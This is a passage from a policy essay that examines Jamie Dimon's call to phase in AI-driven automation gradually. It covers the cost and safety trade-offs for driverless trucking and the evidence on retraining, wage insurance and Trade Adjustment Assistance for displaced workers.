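Dimon's own remark about competitors is the biggest problem for his proposal. Suppose a haulage company has 1,000 drivers paid the official median of $58,600 a year, and assume, for illustration, that a driverless system costs $10,000 a year for each driver it replaces. Each driver the company keeps then costs $48,600 a year more than the machine. If the company phases the system in evenly over five years, it keeps an average of 500 drivers and spends about $120 million more than a rival that switches at once. The rival can use that money to cut its prices, and the slower company then loses its customers and has to lay off its drivers anyway.

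It couldn't easily pay for patience out of profits either, because Dimon argues that competition passes the savings from AI on to customers.

A national timetable would solve this for trucking, since every company would face the same delay. Foreign competitors couldn't avoid it either, because a load going from Dallas to Houston has to travel on Texas roads. It would work less well for software or finance, where a foreign company can sell the same service from abroad. But at Davos, Dimon rejected a national order unless it was needed to save society.

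His local alternative makes most sense in a town with one large employer. Local officials may know which workers are close to retirement and who else is hiring, and they can offer tax relief in return for a slower closure. Freight is harder to deal with locally. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix crosses three states, and a company that disliked one state's terms could base its trucks in another. A 1994 federal law also stops states from regulating trucking companies' prices, routes or services, but lets them regulate safety. A state that wanted to protect drivers' jobs would probably have to justify its rules on safety grounds.

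Incentives could make slowing down worthwhile if they covered the whole disadvantage. On the illustrative figures above, covering it for all 2 million drivers would cost about $240 billion over five years, more than any town could afford. National taxpayers would have to pay, or customers would through higher freight prices. Dimon did not say at Davos who should pay.

Automating at once and compensating the drivers might be cheaper. In the same example, keeping a driver at work costs $48,600 a year, while a driver who moves to Dimon's $25,000 job loses $33,600. A government could tax the companies' savings, pay the driver the full difference and still have $15,000 left over. If the machine cost more than $25,000 a year per driver, delay would be cheaper. But compensation, unlike a wage, needs a public programme that reaches the right people on time, and Dimon thinks the last American attempt,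 TAA, was "incredibly poorly done".

Delay may also mean more road deaths. Dimon counts safer roads among the benefits of driverless trucks, and crashes involving large trucks kill about 5,500 people a year in the United States. If driverless trucks prevented half of those deaths, phasing them in evenly over five years would result in nearly 7,000 more deaths than switching at once. Dimon never weighs these deaths against the unrest he fears, as anyone who takes his thought experiment seriously must.

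However, the safety benefit is still unproven. Paxton reported that Aurora had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026. Large trucks in general cover something like 60 million miles for each fatal crash, so Aurora's mileage is too low to show whether autonomous trucks kill fewer people. A gradual start would provide that evidence before the whole fleet depended on the technology, so the first year or two of a phase-in might give up very little.

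### Offices have no button to push

Trucks are an unusually easy case for phased adoption. A regulator can count them and deny them permits, and each driverless truck clearly replaces a driver. In offices, companies may adopt AI through software they already own, and it takes over parts of many people's jobs. In February, Dimon described his bank's use of AI as "really incremental type of things".

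If a tenth of the staff in a 100-person office leave every year and AI removes the need for seven jobs a year, the manager can hire fewer replacements. After five years the office has 65 people and has laid off nobody. A rule against sudden layoffs would never have applied, even though the office lost more than a third of its jobs. As with redeployment at JPMorgan, outside applicants lose out, and a phase-in arranged for existing staff can't help them.

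A government could try to limit the software instead of the layoffs, but then it would have to decide which of JPMorgan's almost 1,000 uses of AI count as labour-saving. A fraud detector, for example, might replace investigators or catch fraud that nobody had time to look for.

Any rule would also rely on employers' stated reasons for cutting jobs. Two executives at Davos expected companies to use AI as an excuse for layoffs, according to Reuters' *Jobs, jobs, jobs* (2026). But if the law made AI layoffs slower or more expensive, they would have a reason to blame something else.

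### What lawmakers and unions have tried

US law already slows large layoffs a little. Employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure, whatever the cause. That is enough time to start looking for work but not to train for a new occupation. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers on its notice form whether automation contributed to the cuts.

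In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. The bill would not slow layoffs but would produce better figures than those available now, although they would still depend on employers' own explanations. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

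California has come closest to a fight over phasing in driverless trucks. Its legislature twice passed bills requiring a human operator in heavy driverless vehicles. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed the bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In August 2026 the state issued its first permits to test heavy driverless trucks, and Aurora and its competitor Kodiak were among the first recipients (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Days earlier, the Teamsters had sued the state's motor vehicle department to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Dimon would allow the trucks gradually and help drivers leave the job, whereas the union was trying to keep the trucks off the road.

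## Whether retraining and income support work

Phased adoption would give displaced workers more time, but they would still need another job or other income. In December 2025, Ma quoted Dimon listing four remedies: retraining, relocation, income assistance and early retirement.

Retraining, relocation, income assistance and early retirement suit different people. Retraining is for someone with years of work ahead whose skills employers no longer want. Relocation helps a person whose skills are still in demand, but in another town. Income assistance covers bills during a job search or a course, or tops up the wage in a lower-paid job. Early retirement is for people too close to pension age to earn back the cost of a new career. It can be very expensive. Paying a 60-year-old half of a $60,000 salary until 65 comes to $150,000, and most Americans can't join Medicare, the public health insurance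 for older people, until they are 65.

Dimon has said little about who would pay. In his April 2026 letter, he did not say how business and government would split the cost, how large relocation grants would be, or at what age early retirement would start. He gave more detail on work skills and the Earned Income Tax Credit.

### Short courses and a bigger tax credit

Dimon wants high schools, community colleges and other providers to offer courses of 12 to 24 weeks in fields such as nursing, advanced manufacturing, cyber security and data science. The courses would lead to certificates and count towards a degree. He also wants the federal government to ask every school to report what jobs its students get and how much they earn. He calls this "essentially free" because the money would come from the almost $1 trillion a year the country already spends on schools.

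He wrote that passage about students who leave school without useful skills. A 45-year-old insurance clerk could take the same 24-week course at a community college, but redirected school money wouldn't pay her rent while she studied. The reporting rule might help her more, since she could see which courses lead to jobs before committing six months to one.

The tax credit is closer to what a displaced worker needs. Dimon would double it, pay it monthly and drop the requirement to have children. The maximum is now $7,152 for a worker with two children and $649 for one with none. Suppose a single mother of two moves from driving a truck to stocking shelves and, at the official median pay for each job, her earnings fall from $58,600 to $37,300. Under the 2025 rules she would get a credit of about $4,200. Twice that amount would replace about 40 per cent of her lost pay.

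But a person with no earnings gets no credit, so it can't support anyone through a course. It also wouldn't help a financial analyst whose pay drops from $150,000 to $70,000, because a single parent of two stops qualifying at about $57,000. About 23 million households receive the credit, and the average is $2,900, so doubling it would cost about $67 billion a year, not counting any increase for childless workers. Dimon has "little doubt" that the plan would more than pay for itself over time, but he shows no calculation.

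### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

At Davos, Dimon said Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was supposed to do what he wants, but "it did not work," according to the World Economic Forum transcript. In February he told analysts he thought the programme dated from Bill Clinton's presidency, according to JPMorgan Chase's transcript, but Congress first authorised it in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In 1993, under Clinton, it began to cover workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada.

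Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, describes a programme for displaced workers that politicians repeatedly expanded and then restricted. In its first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and in 1980 officials approved nearly 700,000 workers. The Reagan administration then took a stricter approach, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent to below 15 per cent within a year.

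To get help, a group of laid-off workers, or their union or employer, had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Approved workers could train for a new occupation at public expense. When their unemployment insurance ran out, they could draw weekly payments of the same size while they trained, for up to 130 weeks in total. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could choose wage insurance instead, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023) sets out these rules. The programme did not offer early retirement, although Dimon included it when he described the programme at Davos.

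TAA is closed to new workers. The U.S. Department of Labor has had no power to investigate petitions since 1 July 2022, and by December 2024 there was a backlog of 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). Workers whose groups won approval earlier keep a lifetime right to training. The department's 2027 request for them was $28.8 million, compared with the $790 million Congress provided in 2017, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. House Democrats introduced a bill to revive the programme in March 2026, and it went to committee (LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026)). Under the programme's old eligibility test, a worker displaced by AI would qualify only if foreign competition had also played a part.

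### Did the training pay off?

The evaluation that most damaged TAA's reputation came from Mathematica, a research company hired by the Department of Labor. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) followed workers in 26 states who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. They matched each participant with a similar manufacturing worker from the same area who claimed unemployment insurance but was not eligible for TAA, and compared the two groups over four years.

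Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, compared with 6 weeks for the comparison group. About 51 per cent of participants gained a qualification, compared with 21 per cent of the other group. But in the fourth year participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group, and only 37 per cent of those who had trained for an occupation were working in it. Mathematica estimated the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, counting lost earnings and the cost of services.

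Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Some Labor Department investigators approved many more petitions than others, and groups were assigned to investigators almost at random, so similar groups from the same industry could have very different odds of approval. Hyman used these differences and census records on about 300,000 workers to estimate the program's effect. He estimated that people who took up TAA gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

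By the tenth year, however, the two groups had the same annual income. Hyman found that the gain faded only in states where training was short, and he suspects that the skills people learned there went out of date. Training cost about $10,000 a year and extended payments about $15,000 a year, and two years of both cost about as much as the worker gained. Hyman estimates the return on the spending at between zero and 9.1 per cent a year.

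The recession probably explains more of the disagreement than the length of the study does, because Hyman's gains were large early on and a four-year study should have detected some of them. Mathematica's comparison workers mostly found jobs before the crash of 2008, while many trainees finished their courses in the middle of it. The two groups may also have differed in ways that matching could not correct. People with good job offers don't sign up for a year of classes, so those who enrolled may have had worse prospects from the start. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, they found that TAA had raised employment by the end of the four years and left earnings unchanged. They regard this as the most favourable estimate.

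Hyman's method handles the enrolment problem better, so his study is the better guide to the effects of training in ordinary times. Mathematica's study is a useful warning about what happens when people finish training and few employers are hiring, which is the situation Dimon fears.

### Topping up a lower wage

The evidence for wage insurance is stronger. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. The younger group could still get TAA's training and payments, so the comparison shows what the option of wage insurance added. Rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, and the economists removed that effect using workers of the same ages whose petitions had failed.

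Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Over four years, it raised earnings by more than $18,000, excluding the subsidy. Workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 over the same period. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner, with no sign that they settled for worse jobs. The government gained money overall because it collected more tax and paid less unemployment insurance.

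The employment advantage had disappeared by the fourth year. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and TAA training might have similar long-run effects. A Canadian trial that offered a more generous subsidy had only modest results. It required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and in the American study over 40 per cent of eligible workers who found a job took longer than that.

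TAA's version would also have done little for the people Dimon worries about. It covered only new jobs paying $50,000 or less, according to The Century Foundation, so the analyst who falls from $150,000 to $70,000 would have got nothing. The worker in Dimon's 2025 example, who falls from $150,000 to $30,000, would have got $5,000 a year towards a loss of $120,000. Without the cap on payments, the same formula would give that worker $60,000 a year, and taxpayers might object to paying that much to someone who used to earn more than they do.

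### Is "did not work" fair?

It is fair to the programme as a whole, mainly because TAA reached so few people. Leibenluft cites an estimate that imports from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 started training annually. Many who qualified waited months or years for help.

But Dimon's verdict is too harsh on the remedies, and it would also count against his own proposals, since three of his four were in the programme. Hyman's results suggest that training helped, and wage insurance did well. The process of deciding who deserved help failed. A similar programme for workers displaced by AI would probably do worse, since employers' stated reasons for layoffs are already unreliable. Leibenluft therefore favours better support for all displaced workers, whatever the cause.

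Turning people away may also have political consequences. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist whose work Leibenluft describes, studied the 2004 presidential election and found that voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where more workers had been refused TAA. If Dimon wants these remedies to prevent unrest, a programme that promises help and then withholds it could be worse than he thinks.

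### Training with employers, and help with moving

Training works better when it leads to a job that employers are trying to fill. In sectoral programmes, trainers choose an industry with local vacancies, design the course with employers, and help trainees find jobs and deal with practical problems such as childcare. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that they raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent. These results are better than TAA's, and the courses often last only a few months, which supports Dimon's preference for short training.

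However, the programmes screened applicants for motivation and basic skills, and mostly served low-wage workers. A $32,000 job is a good result for someone who earned $25,000, but a displaced bank employee who earned $90,000 could finish the same course, get the same job and lose most of her income.

Employers can also run such schemes themselves. In the 1960s the meatpacking company Armour agreed with its unions to set up an automation fund, which helped displaced workers retrain and move. According to Leibenluft, the fund's managers learned from early failures and changed what they offered. The fund is probably the nearest precedent for the local arrangements Dimon described at Davos, although it depended on unions, and few American office workers belong to one.

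Relocation support has been tested less. TAA paid at most $1,250 towards a move, and in 2021 fewer than 1 per cent of participants received an allowance for moving or for a distant job search. This low take-up reflects the size of the grant more than whether moving helps. Hyman found that in areas with high unemployment, TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market, apparently because training gave them more jobs to choose from. In Germany, Marco Caliendo and colleagues (2017) found that unemployed people who moved with a public subsidy got better-paid and more stable jobs than those who did not take part. Moving would help less if AI removed the same office jobs in every city.

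Income assistance has the strongest support of Dimon's four remedies, provided that it takes the form of wage insurance. Payments alone look weaker, since people in the Mathematica study who drew them without training did somewhat worse than those who trained. Early retirement doesn't return people to work, though it may be the kindest option for a 62-year-old.

### When the next job is at risk too

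Almost all of this evidence comes from workers who lost jobs while most other occupations were still hiring. The study most relevant to AI, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) by Hyman and three co-authors, examined 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but about a quarter less than other workers. Among these exposed workers, those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. The gains were concentrated in the most recent years, when employers were short of staff.

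That is encouraging about the workers' ability to learn, but most of them had not lost their jobs to AI, and the study ends before the most capable systems arrived. The study also raises a doubt about Dimon's recommended courses, which include data science, programme management and computer science alongside nursing and welding. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a 24-week programming course is a much riskier choice in 2026 than it was in 2016. A short course wastes less time if the job disappears, but Hyman's older results suggest that its benefits also fade sooner.

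Some people exposed to AI need more help than others. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated in early 2026 that about 6 million of the roughly 37 million Americans in the most exposed occupations were poorly placed to adapt because of low savings, age, narrow skills or a lack of other work nearby. Many of them are clerks and administrative assistants. A programme that began with this group would be far cheaper than one for everybody, but it would leave out well-paid professionals, who could lose more in dollars.

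Expanding these programmes to many more people would affect their results as well as their cost. At the cost Hyman reported, two years of training and payments for 1 million people would come to about $50 billion, more than sixty times what Congress gave TAA in 2017. If they all trained as electricians or nurses, they would crowd those jobs just as the truck drivers would crowd shelf-stocking. Wage insurance has a similar weakness, because it gets people into jobs faster, which may lengthen other people's searches when vacancies are scarce. Hyman and colleagues warn that their cost estimate ignores such effects, which would matter if the programme covered many more people.

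One advantage of wage insurance over retraining is that officials and workers don't have to predict which jobs will last. It tops up the pay from whatever job a person finds, and could do so again if that job is lost too. But it doesn't help people who can't find work. If AI removed jobs faster than new ones appeared, those people would depend on income assistance, and in most states unemployment insurance stops after 26 weeks or less.
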